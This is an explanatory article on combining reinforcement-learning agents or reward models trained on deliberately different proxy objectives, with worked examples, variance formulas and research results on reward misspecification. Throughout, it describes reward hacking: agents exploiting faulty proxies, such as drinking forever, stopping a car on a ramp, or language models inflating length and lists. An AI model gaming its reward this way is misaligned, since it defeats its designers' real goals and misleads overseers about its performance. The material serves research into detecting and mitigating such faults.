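# Combining the actions of agents trained on deliberately different objectives

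## What is being combined, and how an objective can be wrong

Combining agents trained on different objectives is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Several agents learn the same task, each from a different objective, or statement of what the designers want, and another component combines their choices into one decision. The designers expect each objective to be faulty but hope the faults differ enough for the agents to correct one another. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what a fault in an objective is.

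### An agent and its reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a small test world called Hungry Thirsty to study how experts write rewards. The agent moves around a grid, four squares by four in most of the study's sessions, with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps, and on each it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step except the one right after it eats. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designers'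 true objective is for the agent to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Written as a reward, this objective gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step.

Suppose the agent stands at the water, hungry but no longer thirsty. Its action value, or Q-value, for a move is its estimate of the total future reward from making that move now. Drinking again would waste a step, so under the true objective it has a slightly lower action value than walking towards the food, and an agent with accurate estimates will walk.

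Many agents learn slowly from a reward this sparse, so designers usually train on a proxy reward that gives more frequent guidance. One expert in the study assigned a reward to each condition by how good it seemed: −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this proxy is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out, even though each value looks sensible on its own. Standing there gives 0.3 a step, or up to 30 over 100 steps. When the food is at its furthest, nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of reaching it before getting thirsty again, and a thirsty agent receives −1 for each step back to the water.

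Drinking forever is an exploit, an action that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true objective (here, zero). The expert's reward contains a misspecification, a difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes which behaviour is best. Such mistakes are common even among experts. Of the 30 experts Booth and colleagues observed, 83% wrote rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% wrote rewards that worked when they were in opposite corners.

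Some differences between objectives do no harm. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified model of training, an error can even help. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the learner from settling on it, and so speed up its progress towards a good one.

Language models learn from proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the main sources of reward: a model fitted to human preferences, an AI judge, or an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests. The preference model gives higher reward to surface features that annotators tended to approve of, such as an authoritative tone. Training with an AI judge reinforces errors the judge misses, and a checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky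 guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

### Three kinds of misspecification

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies by what is wrong with them and illustrates each kind with an example from road traffic.

A proxy can include the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Many rewards combine several terms, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions task progress, control cost and smoothness as typical components. Suppose the designers care about commuting time and also about acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. If the proxy gives acceleration too little weight, the agent will accept too much pollution for a slightly faster trip.

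A proxy can also measure the wrong concept. Pan and colleagues trained models to control a car joining a highway, using average vehicle speed as a proxy for commuting time. Small models learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. The average commute got much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

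The remaining kind of wrong objective is one whose scope is too narrow. A city that finds it too costly to monitor every road might measure speed only on its highways. An agent trained on that measurement can improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks, and training on five of them lowered the true objective. Those five were three of the four proxies that measured the wrong concept, one of the four with wrong weights, and the only one with too narrow a scope. These counts are too small to show that wrong weights are safer than the other errors. In an Atari game, training on a misweighted proxy did not lower the true objective in the main comparison, but with longer training the true objective fell after improving early on.

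Whether combining proxies corrects their faults depends on the kind of fault. If one proxy gives acceleration half and another one and a half times its proper weight, their average weights it correctly, provided both use the same units. But if every proxy measures only highways, their average still leaves out local streets.

### Why a safe proxy is so hard to write

It would be simpler to write one proxy with no exploits and train one agent on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding that is. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

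J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that switching from one policy to the other raises the first score and lowers the second. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never lower the other score.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 0, 0] rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The proxy ranks these two outcomes in the wrong order, so it is hackable with respect to the true reward. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable if the robot cannot partly clean a room, because omitting one room from the reward can make outcomes tie but cannot reverse their order.

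That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same total, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. If the set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent. "Contains an open set" means, roughly, that for some policy the set also includes every slight variation of its probabilities. This holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies that are nearly optimal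 under the proxy, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. On these sets, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true objective is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as that objective does.

The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each situation and action is multiplied by how often the policy ends up there. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other, and a rich enough set of policies includes two that differ by that change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem from a broader theory that also covers agents that plan with a faulty model of their surroundings.

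The result has limits. On a finite set of policies, there are non-trivial safe proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. A proxy also counts as hackable if a reversal exists, even though training may never run into it; Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition built around a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates this definition as requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward only in the situations that the base policy visits. Under this restatement, hacking occurs when training on the proxy yields a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

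Even so, designers who cannot write the true objective should expect any single proxy to have exploits. Combining is attractive because different proxies may have different exploits. For example, three cleaning robots could have the proxies [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. Each proxy is hackable, but their sum is [1, 1, 1], the true reward. If all three designers leave out the kitchen, however, the sum won't reward cleaning it either.

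A sum of proxies is still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it too. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found that adding rewards together can itself create a fault. They trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short answer, both reasonable in themselves. In one example, the model trained on the sum gave a bare eight-token answer, which was wrong.

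### One target or several people

Errors can cancel only if there is a correct answer. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two views of voting that apply equally to agents. In the first, some options really are better than others, each vote is a noisy estimate of which are better, and the election is meant to identify them. In the second, voters want different things and the election is meant to find a compromise. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls these "objective" and "subjective" social choice.

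Three thermostat settings of 18, 21 and 24 degrees have an average of 21. If they are three estimates of the temperature a museum needs for its paintings, and that temperature is 21, averaging removes the errors completely. If they are the wishes of three people who share an office, the average leaves two of them three degrees from the setting they want. Discarding the most extreme value is a sensible precaution in the museum, but in the office it means ignoring one person's wishes.

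Agents trained on different proxies for one designer's wishes are in the museum's position. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues for inferring the true objective by treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, given the training situations the designer had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this to several rewards. Designers write a separate reward for each environment, and a statistical procedure treats each one as evidence about a common true reward.

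Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study individuals with different reward functions and different best policies, and look for a collective policy that is fair by the standards of voting theory. A system's builders can also be wrong about whether the individuals share an objective. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual way of training language models on human preferences treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. When the annotators hold different values, fitting a single reward to their answers amounts to an election under a rule that nobody openly chose.

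### Where the combining happens

The procedure that turns several agents' outputs into one decision is the aggregation rule, and the component that applies it and acts is the arbitrator. Designers can combine at several points:

- Rewards: the designers merge the proxy rewards into one number and train a single agent on it.
- Action values: each agent estimates what every available action is worth under its own reward, and the arbitrator adds up the estimates.
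- Votes: each agent names or ranks the actions it favours, and the arbitrator counts.
- Weights: engineers average the internal parameters of several trained networks to make one network.
- Output probabilities: each model assigns a probability to every possible next action or word, and the arbitrator averages or multiplies them.
- Distillation: a new model learns to imitate several specialists, models that each trained on one domain or one reward.

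Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the first two a common framework. It keeps the rewards separate, as a list of numbers, while the agent learns, and uses a utility function to reduce the list to a single number when the agent has to choose. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) explains that this reduction is unavoidable because one policy may do better than another on some objectives and worse on others, and the list alone does not show which is better overall.

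Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley want to use this framework against misspecification. In their funding proposal on Manifund, *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, several practitioners would read the same task description and independently write a reward each. One agent would then receive all the rewards as a list and choose actions using a utility function. Candidates for this function include the mean, the median and the worst score on the list. The test would start from the rewards that Booth and colleagues collected, in a setting where the experimenters know the true objective and the agent does not. The proposal reports no results.

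The project is modeled on a practice at NASA in the late 1980s, where separate teams wrote specifications and programs for the same job so that comparing the results would reveal mistakes. The comparison works to the extent that the teams make different mistakes. Vamplew and his colleagues name strongly correlated errors as one of two ways the project could fail. They consider this "very unlikely" given the analysis by Booth and colleagues.

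The analysis by Booth and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They report that 83% of their experts designed rewards the same way, scoring how good each condition seemed without asking what would accumulate over time, and they name this neglect as the main cause of invalid rewards. A second expert assigned −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to the four conditions listed earlier. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward is again to stay hungry at the water. The average of the two experts' rewards still gives the agent 0.4 a step for doing so. A policy that is best under each of two rewards, with future steps discounted equally, is also best under their average and under the worst-score rule, so neither method would have prevented this behavior.

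Two experts out of 30 are not conclusive evidence, and the method can still work when errors overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the software version of the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. The programs shared faults, most of which came from weaknesses in their common specification, but majority voting among three programs was still more reliable on average than a single program.

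## When errors cancel and when they survive

Agents can correct one another only where their mistakes differ. To measure how far that goes, split each agent's score for an option into three parts:

score = true value + shared error + separate error

An option can be an action, a whole policy or a finished answer. The shared error is the part of the error in an option's score that all the agents have in common. An agent's separate error is the rest of its error, which the other agents do not have. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of each separate error, because each agent contributes only a fraction of the average. The shared error stays the same, because it is equal in every score being averaged.

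### Three agents and four options

An invented example shows how different aggregation rules handle the two kinds of error. Option A has a true value of 10, and all three agents score it 10. Options X1, X2 and X3 are exploits with a true value of 0. Agent 1 scores X1 at 12, agent 2 scores X2 at 12 and agent 3 scores X3 at 12, and each agent correctly scores the other two exploits at 0.

| Option | True value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean | Rank points | Minimum |
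|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| X1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Acting alone, every agent would choose an exploit, and two simple ways of combining them do no better. If each agent votes for its top choice, each exploit gets one vote and A gets none. Under random mixing, the arbitrator follows an agent picked at random, which always leads to an exploit.

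The mean selects A, by 10 to 4. So does the minimum rule, which judges each option by its lowest score. Rank points also select A. Each agent gives 3 points to its favourite option, 2 to the next, then 1 and 0, and tied options share their points. A comes second on every list and gets 6 points. Each exploit gets 3 points from one agent and half a point from each of the others, for a total of 4. All three rules take account of how agents rate options other than their favourites, and those ratings are the evidence for A.

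Suppose there is also an option C, which has a true value of 0 but which every agent scores at 11. The mean selects C over A, by 11 to 10, and so does the minimum. With five options, the rank points run from 4 down to 0, and C beats A by 9 to 6. Top-choice voting and random mixing still select the other exploits, so none of these rules selects A. Every agent prefers C to A, so any rule that respects a unanimous preference must reject A.

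### How much averaging removes

Real agents make errors of many sizes on many options, so it helps to work with variances. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do this for groups of AI judges that score a language model's answers, and the arithmetic is the same for agents that score actions. Suppose there are J agents, each agent's error has mean zero and variance s², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is r. The variance of the average error is 1/J² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances, each equal to s², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average rs². So

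variance of the average = (Js² + J(J − 1)rs²) / J² = s²(1/J + (J − 1)r/J).

If the separate errors are independent of one another and of the shared error, r is the fraction of each agent's error variance that is shared. The table gives the variance that remains after averaging when s² = 1.

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
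| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

Averaging the actions of five agents with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of a single agent's, and no number of agents can bring it below 0.5. Adding 95 agents to the original five lowers it only from 0.6 to 0.505. Lowering the correlation among the original five from 0.5 to 0.25 brings it down to 0.4.

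The same formula gives the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent agents would reduce the error as much as the actual group does:

effective number of votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, the effective number is 1.67 for five agents and 1.98 for a hundred. As J grows, it approaches 1/r. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four judges from three families of language models.

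Correlations can also be negative, and then averaging works better than with independent errors. The two traffic proxies that misweight acceleration in opposite directions have errors with a correlation of −1, so their average has no error. With more agents, a weaker negative correlation is enough for complete cancellation. For J agents it is r = −1/(J − 1), which is −0.25 for five agents.

The formula assumes that the agents are equally accurate. When they are not, a plain average can be worse than the best agent alone. If two agents have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the error of their average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce this to 0.8, but the builder has to know which agent is more accurate to set them.

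### What selection pressure does

The variance describes the error on a typical option, but an arbitrator chooses the option with the highest combined score, and a high score is often partly due to a large error in the option's favour. This matters more the more options the system searches. If one option in 10,000 resembles C, a search through 16 options has about a 0.16% chance of finding one, while a search through a million will almost certainly find some.

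Afrin and Shihab put a bound on the damage. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the arbitrator selects the highest-scoring of K options, the expected overstatement (the selected option's score minus its true value) is at most

√(2v ln K).

The proof starts from the fact that the overstatement cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, each term in that sum has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. This sum is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the bound.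 The errors on different options need not be independent.

An agent may also overrate every option in a given situation by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab add the average of these offsets to the bound on overstatement, but a constant offset cannot change which option wins.

Without offsets, and with s² = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Group | v | K = 16 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
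| Five agents, r = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Five agents, r = 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The bound depends on the variance v multiplied by ln K, so dividing v by five offsets raising the number of options, K, to the fifth power. Five independent agents can therefore search about a million options (16^5) with the same bound as one agent searching 16. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five agents can search only about 100.

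The true value lost by choosing badly matters more than overstatement. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected loss, compared with the best of the K options, by 2√(2v ln K). In simulations with normally distributed errors, covering 120 combinations of group size, correlation and number of options, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The bounds are better suited to a system that picks among answers from a fixed source than to one that trains an agent on the combined score. They still hold when earlier scores guide the search, provided the errors remain centred on zero and sub-Gaussian given the search history. Training can break that condition by moving the agent into situations where the scores are less accurate.

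### When a few errors are enormous

The sub-Gaussian assumption also rules out heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are relatively common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model selection by keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has light enough tails, the expected true value of the surviving options keeps rising, without limit if the true value is unbounded. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average across all options before selection, because a very high score is then almost always the result of one enormous error.

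Averaging is a weak defence here. When several independent heavy-tailed errors add up to a very large number, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it, so the average is heavy-tailed too. In the four-option example, the mean score of X1 is a third of agent 1's score, so the mean would select X1 if agent 1 scored it above 30 instead of at 12. Rank points and the minimum would still select A. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper and lower limit also prevents the problem.

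They looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, which rate a language model's output. In one test they used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and in another they scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

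Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. Let the two be normally distributed with variances a and b and covariance c, where a is larger than b. For options that score above a high threshold m, the expected true value is then approximately

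m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Suppose a = 2 and c = 0. With one agent and b = 1, about 67% of a very high score is real. Averaging five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces b to 0.6 and raises the real share to 77%. If their errors were independent, the share would rise to 91%. So when the tails are light, selection is still useful despite shared error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a heavy-tailed case that is worse than the one Kwa and colleagues studied. The error tends to be largest where the true value is smallest, so harder selection drives the true value to its minimum, which is lower than it would be with no selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies as a possible remedy but leave open whether it would work.

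### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

We can't estimate the shared error from the scores without further assumptions. All three agents score C at 11, which would happen if C were worth 11 and no agent had made an error, or if C were worth 0 and every agent had made an error of 11.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Any quantity that varies from option to option and averages zero can be added to the true values and subtracted from every agent's error. This changes the shared error but leaves every score, and therefore every statistic computed from the scores, the same.

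Disagreement between agents therefore measures only separate error. Define it as the average squared distance between the agents' scores and the group's mean score, and assume that any constant offsets are the same for every agent. If the shared error has variance S and each separate error has variance T, then

variance of the average error = S + T/J

expected disagreement = T(J − 1)/J.

With five agents and a total variance of 1 for each, the two move in opposite directions:

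| Shared variance S | Separate variance T | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

An arbitrator that treated agreement among its agents as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in the last group, whose average is the least accurate. Disagreement might still be useful for other purposes, such as choosing training examples. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a small pilot, comparing a language model trained on prompts on which the judges disagreed with one trained on random prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, the model trained on disputed prompts scored an average of 0.023 higher on an outside judge's scale, but the 95% interval (−0.023 to 0.069) includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

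To detect shared error, a builder needs an anchor, a measurement of the true value from outside the group. An exact answer key is ideal, but most anchors contain errors. Subtracting a noisy anchor from every agent's score puts the anchor's error into every agent's apparent error, where it looks exactly like shared error.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors. For each option, they subtract each anchor separately from the group's average score. They then compute the covariance of the two differences across options. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the agents' errors, they contribute nothing to the covariance, which leaves the variance of the group's own error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchor's noise increased, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

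Finding two such anchors is the hard part. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidates, both learned judges, from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. The estimate of 1.5 effective votes for four judges used a single learned judge as its anchor, and independent noise in that judge would make the estimate too low.

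The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the guaranteed limit on the error was no tighter than the range of the scores already implied. The experimenters calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Five judges against one

Mathematics problems with known answers allow a direct check on whether combining leads to better choices. In Afrin and Shihab's main audit, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and five reward models acted as judges. The experimenters ran every possible panel on the same answers, from each judge alone to all five together, so that comparisons between panel sizes would not depend on which judges were in the panel.

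Combining five judges clearly reduced inflated scores but only slightly improved the choice of answer. Compared with one judge, five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the average overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

The experimenters then compared six rules on 120 problems that they had held back for testing, with 32 answers to each problem:

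| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models hidden influences common to the judges | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariances | 10.8% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

No rule reliably chose better answers than the plain mean. The gap between 10.0% and 10.8% comes from a single problem. The rules differed more in overstatement, where the best single judge was 0.104 worse than the mean and only the covariance weights matched it.

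A perfect chooser would have found a correct answer to 36.7% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the possible gain. The model that wrote the answers was weak, with only about 3% correct, and the audit covered one task. Better judges or a stronger model could change the ranking of the rules.

### Agents whose rewards are noisy copies of one reward

Sometimes an arbitrator can see only what each agent would do, not scores like those that judges report. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) study how well a system can do with that information. Their agents are teachers, and the system learns by observing their behaviour.

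Under the paper's assumptions, every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and acceleration. The true objective has a list of weights w*, and teacher i has weights w* plus random noise. The noise is independent across teachers and features, and very large noise is rare. Each teacher follows the best policy for its own weights.

Under these assumptions, random mixing has a guarantee. The system picks one teacher at random and follows that teacher's policy throughout. Its expected true reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of the order of

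d√u + ν√(d/u) + b/√u,

where d is the number of features, u is the average squared noise, and ν and b describe how heavy the noise's tails are. The reason is that a teacher departs from the best policy only when the noise in its reward makes up for the true value lost. Small noise can therefore cause only a small loss. In the four-option example each agent overrates its own exploit by 12, which is enough to make up for the loss of 10, so random mixing loses everything.

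Adding teachers does not close the gap, because each teacher's policy is somewhat worse than the best one, and a random choice among a thousand such policies is no better on average than a random choice among ten. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case. In their example, one of three actions is truly best, but noise makes each action the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers. Different true weights, with different best actions, produce the same even split, so the best action cannot be identified from the teachers' policies alone, even with infinitely many teachers.

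A builder who has the teachers' rewards, not just their actions, is better off. For example, if the true weights are [1, 1], three actions with the features [1, 1], [2, −0.25] and [−0.25, 2] are worth 2, 1.75 and 1.75, so the first is best. A teacher with the weights [1.5, 0.5] values them at 2, 2.875 and 0.625 and chooses the second. A teacher with the weights [0.5, 1.5] chooses the third. Voting and random mixing can't select the first action because neither teacher chooses it. But the average of the teachers' weights is [1, 1], so an agent that uses this average will choose correctly. If the noise in the teachers' weights has mean zero, the average approaches the true weights, w*, as the number of teachers grows.

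Noothigattu and colleagues tested problems of this form using only the choices of 500 simulated teachers, and replaced 0.25 with a range of values. The most common choice was usually wrong when the value was below about 1. Their method searches for the true weights that would best explain how the teachers' choices are divided, and it found the right action every time over much of that range. It works only for problems with a single situation, and only if the distribution of the noise is known.

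The benefit of averaging the weights depends on the teachers' noise being independent, as in the r = 0 column of the variance table. If every teacher's weights contained the same mistake, the average would contain it too.

### Features that no proxy contains

Random noise affects every feature, but designers also often err by leaving a feature out altogether. Reweighting the proxies can repair this only if they meet the span condition, meaning that the true objective is a weighted sum of them.

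Errors can survive even when every feature appears in at least one proxy. Suppose the cleaning robots' true reward is [1, 1, 1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but one designer writes [1, 1, 0] and another writes [0, 1, 1]. Together the two proxies include every room, but their sum is [1, 2, 1], and any weights that value the attic and kitchen correctly will count the bedroom twice. Adding a third proxy of [1, 0, 1] brings the sum to [2, 2, 2], which ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

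*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which designers include too much. The proxies are [0, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 1], and the true reward might be [0, 0, 1]. In the robots' house, the owner would want only the kitchen cleaned, and each designer would have added a different unwanted room. With weights p and q, the weighted sum is [q, p, p + q], so removing the attic and bedroom requires both weights to be zero, which removes the kitchen too.

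Their alternative treats each feature separately and considers every reward that takes each of its weights from one proxy or the other. This gives four candidates here, including [0, 0, 1]. The system does not know which candidate is right, so it should avoid actions that would rule any of them out. In a simulated kitchen, one proxy strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured avocado toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. Only the methods that considered the feature-by-feature candidates saved the flour, because the owner might really want pasta. This approach still cannot restore a feature to which both proxies give zero weight.

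Krasheninnikov and colleagues also propose a method that blends the behaviour of two agents instead of their rewards. When the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the blend always earns an amount between what the two agents earn separately. Adding the rewards can produce results outside that range. The sum of three robots' proxies can be the true reward when no single proxy is, but a sum can also select an option that is worse than either agent's own choice. For example, one agent might score three options 10, 0 and 6, while the other scores them 0, 10 and 6. The sum selects the third option, even if its true value is 0 and the others are worth 5 each.

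The harm from omitting a feature depends on how hard the system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources, where more of one good thing eventually means less of another. They prove that if an agent optimising an incomplete proxy settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for unlimited losses, the true utility can become arbitrarily low.

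Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case the true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

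If the proxies all leave out well-being, an agent that maximises any positive weighting of them will still sacrifice it.

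## Choosing objectives that go wrong in different ways

Averaging reduces only the errors that agents don't share, so a builder needs agents whose errors differ. The table lists six ways to get such agents, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What differs | Errors it can separate | Errors it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Faults in the data, the base model and the goal |
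| Training data | Quirks of one sample | Biases common to all the samples |
| Shaping of one reward | Mistakes made while learning | Every fault in the original reward |
| Base model | Gaps peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most models make |
| Separately written rewards | One designer's wrong weights and oversights | Assumptions common to the designers |
| Rewards with opposite biases | Errors in the weights | Anything that no reward measures |

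A new seed, dataset or base model changes how well an agent pursues a hand-written reward, but doesn't fix the reward's faults. If a reward model learns the reward from human judgements, making the same changes to that model produces a different reward.

### Seeds and training data

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting parameters. Varying the seed only for the output layer takes the least compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) kept one language model frozen and trained ten reward heads on top of it, each a small output layer that turns the model's internal features into a score. The ten heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Because they all share the frozen model's features, none can reward an aspect of an answer that those features don't capture.

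Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it helps to vary the seed earlier, in pretraining. Language models first learn from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then from examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

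The 25 models were about equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. At the largest size, they predicted which summary people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed far more when picking the best of many candidates. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy, and 26% of the time otherwise.

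The experimenters then compared single reward models with groups of five, using each group's mean score to pick an output. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen output beat one from the same language model without any selection:

| Largest reward models | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
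| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger model was trained on the same human preferences, so it could have had some of the same faults. A language model not trained on those preferences also favoured the summaries chosen with different pretraining seeds. Its judgements of the assistant's answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

Some faults persisted even when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Training an assistant on the mean score of a group of reward models raised the share of its answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A model trained to summarise doubled the length of its summaries. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the summarisation data, and every reward model extended that preference to summaries far longer than the examples. A model trained for factual accuracy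 wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

Splitting the training data would not have removed this fault, because a slight preference for length would appear in both halves. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of one preference dataset, then trained an assistant on one model's scores and checked it with the other's. The two scores diverged as the assistant moved away from its starting behaviour, so the split revealed some errors. But both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, which limited how much they could differ.

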